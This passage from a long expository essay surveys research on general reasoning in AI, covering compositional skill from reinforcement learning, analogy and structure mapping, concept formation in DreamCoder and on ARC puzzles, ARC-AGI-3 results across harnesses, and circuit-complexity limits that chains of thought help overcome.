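*Select and Improve* (2026) disagrees with Yuan and colleagues about where the skill comes from. Its problems chain together several calculations, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations greatly improved models whose earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two, but it did not help models that had seen no chains, even though they could do each calculation separately.

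The two results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning with chains of two, which a model sometimes gets right by luck, and training can build on those rewarded successes. A model that starts with longer chains and never succeeds has nothing to learn from. If this is right, reinforcement learning can strengthen even a very weak ability to combine known parts, as long as the model sometimes succeeds at the start.

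The skill also depends on how the parts are arranged. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could solve puzzles with more numbers and produce expressions with unfamiliar structures. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones, and continued to have trouble when most of the operations were on the right, as in a − (b ÷ (c + d)). A rule that worked equally well for any arrangement would not have this weakness. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which uses Yuan and colleagues' string task, also found that reinforcement learning helped with unseen combinations. It gives a proof that, under certain conditions, a model can recombine parts in new ways if its training included the necessary connections between them.

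### Parts, exceptions and idioms

One control model in the Countdown experiment had practiced combining string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown, and it failed completely. So a way of combining parts can be at least partly domain-independent, but the model has to learn the parts separately for each domain.

A reasoner also has to know when the usual way of combining parts doesn't apply. Someone who knows the words "kicked" and "bucket" can't work out from them that "the man kicked the bucket" may mean that he died. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat idioms as exceptions that support their view, because idioms, which aren't compositional, aren't systematic either. For example, the special meaning disappears in "the man kicked over the bucket." But a speaker still has to learn each idiom, and no rule identifies which phrases are idioms.

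Other cases look irregular but may not be. A good book is good to read, while a good rest leaves a person refreshed. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that "good" has one meaning in both, roughly "answers to the relevant interest in such things." This keeps the rule regular, but identifying the relevant interest requires knowledge of books and rests. Someone who has never heard of a flurg can know that a good flurg answers to the relevant interest in flurgs and still be unable to pick one out.

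The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky suggested that the representation of a word such as "coffee" changes with its context. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that reasoning needs stable meanings. In their example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. They are right about this inference, but it doesn't show that every concept is equally stable.

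Things in the world can also combine irregularly. Bleach and ammonia are both useful for cleaning, but mixing them produces a poisonous gas, which nobody could predict from knowing only how each one cleans. A chemist can predict the gas by treating both as molecules, whose atoms recombine in regular ways. Whether a combination follows a rule can therefore depend on how we divide it into parts, so a reasoner that can combine parts still has to find the right ones.

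## Analogy and relational reasoning

A reasoner in an unfamiliar subject might borrow the parts it needs from a subject it already knows. Several cognitive scientists have proposed that knowledge moves between subjects through this kind of analogy. Dedre Gentner holds that an analogy carries over the relations between things but not their individual attributes. Keith Holyoak has studied how people use one solved problem to solve another with the same structure. Douglas Hofstadter made the broadest claim in the title of a 2001 essay, *Analogy as the Core of Cognition*. If they are right, a general reasoning core needs a procedure for matching relations.

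*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) gives this example: 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4. The analogy depends only on the second number in each pair being twice the first. It is no better than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400," although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

### Relations between relations

"The sun attracts the planet" states a relation between two objects. "The planet revolves around the sun because the sun attracts it" states a higher-order relation, because it connects two relations. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that the ability to reason systematically about higher-order relations separates humans from other animals. They accept that human bodies and brains are continuous with those of other animals, but think this continuity hides an equally deep discontinuity between human and animal minds.

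Analogy depends on the ability to compare one relation with another. For example, a pair of identical cups and a pair of identical keys are alike only in that the items in each pair match, and noticing this requires comparing the relation within one pair to the relation within the other. If a single ability of this kind explained why humans can learn so many subjects, it would be a strong candidate for part of a general reasoning core.

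The main objection is that the difference may come from language and other symbol systems (Lupyan, 2008, *Taking symbols for granted?*). Gentner and Christie (2008) agree that relational ability is central to human intelligence, but they argue that it grows out of an inborn capacity and a symbol system that strengthen each other. A child who has learned the word "same," for example, has a reason to look for what cups and keys have in common. Comparing people with animals can't easily show whether the inborn capacity or the symbol system matters more, because only the people have language. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might develop more advanced relational thought if researchers gave them the experiences that lead to it in children.

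### The solar system and the atom

Gentner's main example is the comparison of a hydrogen atom to the solar system. Her theory describes each as a set of objects, attributes of single objects, and relations between objects. The mapping then works as follows:

1. Pair the objects: the sun with the nucleus, and a planet with the electron.
2. Discard the attributes.
3. Try to keep the relations, with the new objects in place of the old ones.
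4. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle.
5. Add to the atom whatever the chosen system contains and the description of the atom lacks.

| Fact about the solar system | Does it carry over to the atom? |
|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | No, because it is an attribute |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | No, because nothing else in the system depends on it |
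| The sun is more massive than the planet | Yes |
| The sun attracts the planet | Yes |
| The planet revolves around the sun | Yes |
| The attraction causes the revolving | Yes, as a new inference if the atom's description lacked it |

Physics connects the relations that carry over. Newton's law of gravitation links the force F to the masses and the distance, and F also determines how the planet p and the sun s accelerate:

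F = m_p × a_p = m_s × a_s

where m is mass and a is acceleration. A weaker attraction would change the distance, and because the force on both bodies is equal, the lighter one accelerates more and does most of the moving. Temperature doesn't appear in the equations. The atom has matching equations, except that its force depends on electric charges where the sun's depends on masses. A reasoner that copied everything would wrongly conclude that the nucleus attracts the electron because of its mass, so someone who knows about atoms still has to check the inferences.

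The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program from the 1980s, carries out this procedure. It receives two descriptions in formal notation, already divided into objects, attributes and relations. It pairs statements that use the same relation, combines the pairs into overall mappings in which each object has one partner, scores the mappings, and copies missing statements from one description to the other. The rules use only the form of the statements, not their subject, so the program is domain-independent.

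David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that the person who writes the descriptions has already done the hard part. That person has picked the few facts about the solar system that matter for the comparison and expressed them in terms that fit the atom, which makes the matching fairly easy. The three argued that forming a description can't be a separate first stage, because which description is useful depends on the analogy.

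Gentner's own paper partly supports this objection. She points out that any relation can logically be rewritten as an attribute, and that "large" implicitly compares an object with a typical one of its kind. She therefore requires the description to reflect how people think about the subject. But because the procedure drops attributes and keeps relations, the choice of notation partly determines the analogy. Relations must also be identical to match, so gravity and electrical attraction correspond only if someone has described both as "attracts."

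Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell's program Copycat builds its description of a problem while solving it. It solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to?" At first it has only the letters. Many small processes then run in a partly random order, each proposing a local feature, such as two neighboring letters being the same or one following another in the alphabet. Proposals that fit together survive and make the program more likely to look for similar features elsewhere. If Copycat treats iijjkk as six separate letters, it changes only the last one and answers iijjkl. If it groups the letters into pairs, it can change the last pair and answer iijjll.

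Copycat avoids the objection by making its own descriptions, but only in one very small domain. Its designers supplied concepts such as "successor," "group" and "last," and its puzzles need few others. They would have to supply many more to apply it to atoms. The Structure-Mapping Engine works in any domain that a person describes for it.

### The radiation problem

Even a perfect matching procedure needs a familiar situation to match with the new one. Mary Gick and Holyoak tested how people find one, using a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. In the puzzle, a doctor wants to destroy a tumor with radiation, but a ray strong enough to do it would also damage the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Webb, Holyoak and Lu later gave the same puzzle to GPT-3 in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large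 Language Models* (2022).

People rarely think of this unaided. Some of Gick and Holyoak's participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. His whole army would set off landmines if it marched down one road, so he splits it into small groups that arrive by different roads. People who had read this story were more likely to solve the medical problem. They were much less likely to solve it if they had also read two irrelevant stories, but many succeeded once someone told them to consider what they had read, so they could use the analogy but had not noticed it.

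GPT-3 behaved in much the same way. Without the story, it proposed injecting a radiation source into the tumor. With the story, it proposed the converging rays. When irrelevant stories were added, it went back to the injection, but it gave the right answer again when prompted to consider the earlier stories. This was one informal test of a famous problem that was probably in GPT-3's training data. But if GPT-3 was simply repeating its training data, it should not have needed the prompt.

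Retrieval depends on knowledge in a way that matching does not. Matching starts with two descriptions, while retrieval has to find one among everything a person remembers, using only the new problem as a cue. A problem about a tumor is more likely to remind someone of hospitals than of fortresses. Someone who had stored the general's story as "many weak forces that meet at one point" would have a better chance of recalling it, but storing it that way requires already understanding what matters in it. Holyoak and his colleagues note that people's use of analogy varies greatly with their expertise in a domain. The matching procedure could therefore be part of a core, but much of its usefulness would depend on what the reasoner had learned and how it had organized that knowledge.

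### The dispute over language models

Webb and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with university students on larger sets of problems. One set, the Digit Matrices, has three-by-three grids of digits with one cell missing, and is based on a standard intelligence test that uses shapes. In one puzzle, the digits rise by 2 across each row. The researchers invented this format, so GPT-3 could not have seen it. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.88 times those of the 40 students when it had to produce the answer, and 6.27 times when it could choose from a list. On letter-string problems like Copycat's, its odds were 1.76 times those of 57 students.

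GPT-3 did worse with stories. It had to pick which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third, and its odds of choosing correctly were 0.37 times those of 54 students. When the matching story was about a different subject, GPT-3's results were not reliably better than chance. This task is the closest to the claim about moving knowledge between subjects. GPT-4 did better on it in an early test.

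Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without training on them. Hodel and West disagreed in *Response* (2023), after retesting GPT-3 and GPT-4 on letter strings with a shuffled alphabet and finding that both did worse. In *Using counterfactual tasks to evaluate the generality of analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Mitchell also found that models did worse with altered alphabets. Like Mystery Blocksworld, these tests change an arbitrary convention but keep the structure of the problem. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues did the same with other tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9, and took a drop in accuracy as a sign that a model relied on habits suited to the usual convention.

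In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered task also requires counting, which language models were known to be bad at. One of their alphabets began x y l k w b f z t. In one problem, "q a h v" becomes "q a h m," and the solver has to change "k w b f" in the same way. In this alphabet, m comes two places after v and t comes two places after f, so the answer is "k w b t." A solver could understand the analogy and still get the answer wrong by miscounting.

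Ninety-nine people attempted problems with steps of one place in the alphabet, and 97 attempted problems with steps of two. GPT-4 on its own did much worse than the people. A version that could write and run code used it to look up the letters' positions. This version got 40 of 60 problems right with steps of one and 30 of 60 with steps of two, and its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the people's. Its accuracy was about the same with a newly shuffled alphabet. On one type of problem it got nine out of ten wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the step.

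The counting explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once. The version with code could also write out its reasoning first, while the version without code was told to give only the answer, so some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning. The reply does show that a drop on an altered task can have causes other than a lack of abstraction. The models are also old, and newer ones coped much better with arbitrary names in the planning tests described earlier.

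### Variables inside a language model

Scores alone don't show whether a model uses abstract relations. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for them inside Llama 3 70B, an open model. The model had to continue patterns of random words. After "lamp river lamp" and "dog cloud dog," it should complete "book fish" with "book," because the pattern is ABA. If the examples follow ABB, the answer is "fish." The model was right 95% of the time.

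The researchers found three groups of attention heads, which here move information between words instead of board squares:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words within an example and represent each by its role. The last "lamp" becomes an A because it matches the first word.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, find the pattern of roles in the examples and predict that the next item should be another A.
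3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, look up which word is A in the current example and produce "book."

To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues built pairs of inputs in which the same word played role A in one and role B in the other. Copying the relevant activations from one input to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero when they switched off the heads with the strongest effects, but they had to switch off almost all the other heads in the same layers to do the same damage.

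This is a domain-independent procedure in a trained network, reasonably close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind needs. Its representations of roles keep some information about the particular words, so it is not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this may explain why the subject matter of a problem affects how well language models reason about it, as it does with people. The task also involves only one relation, whether two words are the same, and has no counterpart to the causal relations in the analogy between the atom and the solar system.

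Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on a similar task to find out where the mechanism comes from. They replaced a network's representation of the role and measured how often the network then gave the other pattern's answer. With two patterns and a vocabulary of 100 words, it did so 5% of the time. This rose to 95% with ten patterns, and it nearly always happened with two patterns and at least 500 words. With little variety, a network could do well by learning facts about particular words. If the vocabulary was small and each word had appeared in only one role, the network failed when the roles were reversed.

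The intervention also worked every time in a plain network with no attention heads. Varied data therefore mattered far more than the network's design, which fits the idea that a short learning rule develops abstract procedures when training requires them. But Li and Webb's transformers reproduced only the first of the three groups of heads and applied the pattern to new words by a different method.

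### Examples from other domains

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, tested something closer to the original proposal. They gave language models solved examples from one reasoning benchmark before asking questions from another, without changing the models' parameters. Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, had its largest gain on puzzles about putting things in order. Its score on these puzzles rose by up to 12.3 percentage points after examples of proofs from stated rules, and by up to 11.7 points after examples from school mathematics.

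Small models often did worse with the examples. In the most extreme case, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 fell by 27.6 points, to 65.4%, on a test of logical deduction when a program chose examples by the words they shared with the question. The 27-billion-parameter version gained 0.8 points from examples chosen the same way. When examples were chosen by overall similarity of meaning instead, the smaller version fell by only 2.4 points.

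Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to examples whose reasoning has a compatible structure, which can supply a step the model would have left out. That would be structure mapping in Gentner's sense. However, four of the six benchmarks test closely related kinds of logical deduction, so most of the transfer was between similar tasks, and mathematics examples might help just by demonstrating careful work. A program also retrieved the examples for the model, and retrieval is the step that people given the radiation problem often missed.

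## Forming new concepts from few examples

Recombination and analogy work with concepts the reasoner already has. In a sufficiently new subject, the reasoner lacks the useful concepts and has to make them. One account treats concept formation as compression, so that a new concept is worth having if its definition and the old solutions rewritten with it take less space together than the original solutions did.

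Suppose a programmer has written several programs that each contain the same 20 symbols of code, which go through a list and do something to every item. She can define this fragment once, under a name, for 22 symbols, and then use it in any program for 4. The concept pays when

22 + 4 × uses < 20 × uses

| Programs using the fragment | Symbols without the concept | Symbols with it |
|---|---|---|
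| 1 | 20 | 26 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 34 |
| 10 | 200 | 62 |

The test contains nothing about lists, so it works in any subject where people can write solutions as programs. It also gives some reason to expect the concept to help next time, since a fragment that keeps turning up in old solutions will probably turn up in new ones. (The same preference for short descriptions can serve as a formal prior over explanations.)

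### DreamCoder

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, present a program that forms concepts in this way. It receives a set of problems, each defined by a few examples, and a small library of basic operations. It then repeats a cycle with three phases:

1. Solve: DreamCoder tries out programs built from its library, starting with those that a neural network rates as most likely, and keeps the ones that fit the examples.
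2. Abstract: it rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms to bring out the fragments they share. It adds a fragment to the library if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
3. Dream: it assembles random programs from the library and turns them into made-up problems. It trains the network on these and on problems it has already solved, so that the network gets better at guessing which operations a problem needs.

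The rewriting is necessary because two solutions can share an idea without sharing any obvious piece of code. For example, one early solution doubles every number in a list, and another subtracts one from every number. There are about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings of this pair, and some of them expose the shared operation of doing something to every item, which programmers call "map."

Later concepts build on earlier ones. DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest number, and used that in turn to find the nth largest. Finally, it learned to sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five calls to the learned library, but it would need 32 calls if written only in the starting operations. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding that longer version by brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years.

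They explain the difference with a rough formula for the size of the search, breadth^depth. Depth is the length of the program, and breadth is the number of plausible operations at each step. With ten plausible operations, a program of 32 steps is one of 10³² candidates. If a larger library raises the breadth to 30 but cuts the program to five steps, there are only about 24 million candidates. The network then reduces the breadth.

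On 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. In another test, it received numerical data for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, along with arithmetic and a few operations on lists. After eight cycles, it had learned 93% of them. It had also invented parts of vector algebra and a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electric force. The transformer trained on planetary orbits learned no such law, but its task was harder. DreamCoder's data came from the laws themselves, so someone had already chosen the relevant quantities.

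Ellis and colleagues applied the same cycle to eight domains, and each domain ended up with its own library. The drawing library has routines for polygons and spirals, and the block-building library has routines for arches and staircases, none of which are useful for editing text. The starting operations also differed. The drawing program, for example, began with a pen it could move. So a largely domain-independent procedure produced mostly domain-specific concepts. Ellis and colleagues suggest a library shared across domains as future work, though they doubt that learning everything from a minimal start is the best route. Learning the standard operations on lists from almost nothing took about a year of processor time.

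### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Many of DreamCoder's concepts were ones that people had found before. John Wentworth expects this to happen very widely. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he proposes that the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much simpler than the system itself. The air in a room has an enormous number of molecules, but its effect on a thermometer or a balloon depends on little more than its temperature and pressure. Wentworth thinks that people's everyday concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. He adds elsewhere that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

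*Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's research, separates the claim that many learners use similar abstractions from his mathematical description of those abstractions, which could be wrong even if the claim is true.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. DreamCoder found "map" and the inverse-square law without anyone defining them, but people had chosen its problems, many of them from physics revision sheets, so human concepts were likely to compress those problems well. The orbit transformer didn't learn the concept of force, but it was trained only on orbits, and that training never required the concept.

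One commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* considers the strong form of the hypothesis mostly false. The commenter argues that abstractions differ across languages, cultures and academic fields even though human brains are nearly identical, and that AI systems will differ from us much more than we differ from each other. This objection is serious for concepts like "blue," whose boundaries people can draw in many places, but it seems weaker for "apple" or "tree."

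If Wentworth is right, an AI system might share most of our concepts. His hypothesis would explain why separate learners end up with similar concepts, but it gives no reason to think that the full set is small, whether we measure it in program length or in parameters. Each concept is small compared with the thing it summarizes, but there are a great many things to summarize, and a system that reasons about cooking, law and geology needs the concepts of all three.

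### Chollet's definition of intelligence

A test of concept formation has to separate new concepts from remembered ones. For this purpose, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns priors (what it has at the start) and experience (what it learns from) into skill at tasks it hasn't met before. Suppose two people pass the same Italian exam, one after 50 hours of lessons and the other after 500. Their skill is equal, but the first acquired it more efficiently, unless she needed fewer lessons because she already spoke Spanish.

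Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with colored grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule. The solver has two attempts, and every cell must be right. In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the solver must color each box by its position: red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right, yellow on the left, magenta in the middle and black in the corners. To make comparisons between solvers fair, Chollet allows only priors like the core knowledge that Spelke and Kinzler attribute to infants, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

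Critics have objected to both the definition and the test. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. According to *Continual-ARC* (2026), ARC can't distinguish a memorized answer from an abstract skill, because it tests each acquisition only once.

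A score alone is also a poor measure of efficiency. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

### CompressARC

*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) applies the compression account to an individual puzzle, giving figures for the length of the rule and the length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained.

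| | Rule | Grids, given the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting description | 17.9 | 12,359.0 | 12,376.9 |
| Correct rule | 127.4 | 1,711.3 | 1,838.7 |

The correct rule is seven times as long, but it removes far more description than it adds, because the solver can work out the output grids from the rule and the input grids alone.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built a small neural network, CompressARC, on this principle. It has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle it starts again from random parameters and learns only from that puzzle, for about 20 minutes. The network turns an input of random numbers, z, into a complete set of grids, including the missing one. Training then minimizes

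L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy

The first term is the amount of information about the puzzle that z carries, measured by how far its distribution is from pure noise. The second is the information needed to correct the network's version of the known grids. No term refers to the missing grid, so the network fills it in with whatever its short description of the known grids implies. The formula also has no term for the network's own parameters, so L only approximates the length of a full program.

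After 50 training steps on the puzzle with the boxes, the network had copied the dividing lines. By step 350, it was giving most boxes the right color. At the end, z contained the positions of the lines and a table matching directions to colors, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

CompressARC solved 20% of the puzzles in ARC's public evaluation set. An ordinary image-processing network trained on the same tiny amount of data solved 0.75%. Most of the difference must come from structure that Liao and Gu built in. Their network automatically treats a puzzle the same way if someone rotates it, flips it, swaps its colors or reorders its examples. It also has special layers for shifting a pattern by one cell and for carrying information across the grid in a straight line. Liao and Gu used ARC's training puzzles to help design these layers, and they describe the architecture as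 heavily engineered. The network has few parameters, but some of its inductive bias is specific to colored grids.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient, attracted far more attention. Drawing on ideas about the brain, they built a model with 27 million parameters in two connected modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. It scored 41% on the same set of puzzles.

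The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, then tested the model and its components. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on hidden puzzles, which is still impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points, so the two modules matter little. A less prominent part of the design, in which the model feeds its answer back into itself and revises it, mattered more. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points. The gain came mainly from revising during training, since a model trained with many revisions did well even when it had to answer without revising.

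When it answers a puzzle, the model receives only the new grid and a code number for the puzzle, without the puzzle's examples. It must have learned during training what that number stands for. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it on 560 similar puzzles and on the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, but withheld the grids it would have to solve. ARC Prize repeated the training without the similar puzzles.

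| System | Training material | Score on public evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | The puzzle itself | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Examples from all 400 evaluation puzzles | 31% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Those examples and 560 similar puzzles | 41% |

The model kept about three-quarters of its full score without the similar puzzles. ARC Prize concludes that the model mostly learns a separate solution for each puzzle it will face, and guesses that the model would score about as well as CompressARC if it trained on one puzzle at a time. The model cannot attempt a new puzzle without more training.

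Its skill at Sudoku is equally narrow. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, after training on nine-by-nine Sudokus, the model solved 63.5% of hard puzzles of that size but none of the four-by-four ones, which are much easier for people. It filled in 29% of the empty cells correctly in the four-by-four puzzles, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four digits.

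### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the revising and dropped most of the rest. Her Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters in a single network with two layers. It keeps track of the question x, its current answer y, and a set of working notes z, which are numbers and not text:

1. Update z six times, using x, y and z.
2. Update y once, using y and z.
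3. Do all of this three times to complete one improvement step.
4. Repeat for up to 16 improvement steps.

The same two layers therefore run up to 336 times on one puzzle, so the model doesn't duplicate machinery across layers as an ordinary transformer does. It has few parameters but does a lot of computation for its size.

It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger language model, scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the smaller model won that year's first prize for a paper. A version with 5 million parameters solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 examples. Doubling its layers from two to four, with fewer updates in each round, lowered this to 79.5%.

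These are separate networks for separate kinds of puzzle. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, also attribute part of the ARC score to a step outside the network that picks the most common of its answers to many altered copies of each puzzle. The Tiny Recursive Model shows that a few million parameters can hold a good method for one kind of puzzle, but it is much weaker evidence that they could hold a general reasoner.

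### ARC-AGI-3

Large language models score far higher than any of these small systems, and on ARC-AGI-1 they did so before the small systems appeared. Liao and Gu cite a score of 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 in 2024. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which for each level is

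score = (human's actions / AI's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. An AI system that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. At the launch in March 2026, people had solved every game, while the best AI score was 0.37%, or 0.50% after ARC Prize revised its figures the next month. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later. Opus 5 then reached 30.2%.

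In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. In the higher-scoring setup, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Astra also formed concepts as it played. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record rules and plans. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" meant a sequence of changes to two colored mechanisms. When ARC Prize let it write code, it built a separate library of tools for each game, as DreamCoder did for each domain. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program for finding routes, another for combat and a third for predicting patrols.

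### What the two harnesses show

The two results come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that earlier work stays available.

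| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The model was the same in both cases, so its parameters can't explain the gap. They evidently contain the ability to work out a game, but what Astra works out about a particular game exists only in its record of play. If the harness discards part of that record, Astra has to rely on its notes or work things out again. On runs solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (pieces of text) with the adapter. The ability therefore belongs to the model and its memory together, and a test that restricts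 the memory will underestimate it. It is harder to say in detail what the memory contributes, because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning from outsiders.

Some harnesses supply knowledge as well as memory. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had designed for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out such harnesses but accepts general settings that every customer can use. With such settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%.

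These scores still don't account for most of what the models had learned beforehand, which Chollet's definition requires. ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's actions within a game, and Astra needs fewer of them than most people, but nobody has measured how much its training on other material helped. That training may have included similar games, since the format had been public for months. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

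## Chain of thought as serial computation

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer and can read back as it continues. It is a candidate for part of a general reasoning core because it works the same way in every subject and lets a model carry out computations too long for one pass through its layers. The text can also help with later answers. GPT-6 Astra did much better at new games when its software kept the reasoning it had written on earlier moves.

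### Why answering at once has limits

A transformer processes all the words in parallel within each layer, so its fixed number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another, however long the problem is.

Computer scientists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve under three conditions:

- Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half of its inputs are 1), and can take any number of inputs.
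- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- The depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays the same however long the input is.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) outline how such proofs work in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Each part of each layer can be replaced by a small circuit of fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed total depth. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages information over many words.

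The result assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so about 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 bits for a million. This is just enough to tell every position apart. With a fixed number of bits, transformers fall into a smaller class, AC⁰, which has no majority gates. Transformers in this class can't tell whether a long string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits but also have a maximum input length, so neither assumption describes them exactly.

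Nobody has proved that TC⁰ excludes any problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, though almost all specialists think it does. The claims below about what transformers cannot do depend on conjectures of this kind.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, someone repeatedly swaps two of them, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. There are only 120 possible arrangements, and a child could do the task with a pencil, but specialists believe the problem lies outside TC⁰. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five or more objects is complete for the larger class NC¹, meaning that any problem in NC¹ can be converted into it. The same holds for tracking objects by sight, according to a proof in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026).

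A parallel computer can save time by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but it does grow, and nobody knows a method that needs the same number for every length. (For four cups, such a method exists.)

With a chain of thought, the model can write down the arrangement after every swap.

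| Swap | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Positions 2 and 3 | B C E D A |
| Positions 1 and 5 | A C E D B |
| Positions 2 and 4 | A D E C B |

The model needs to read only the previous line and the next swap to write each new line. A thousand swaps take a thousand lines, but the lines don't get harder to write.

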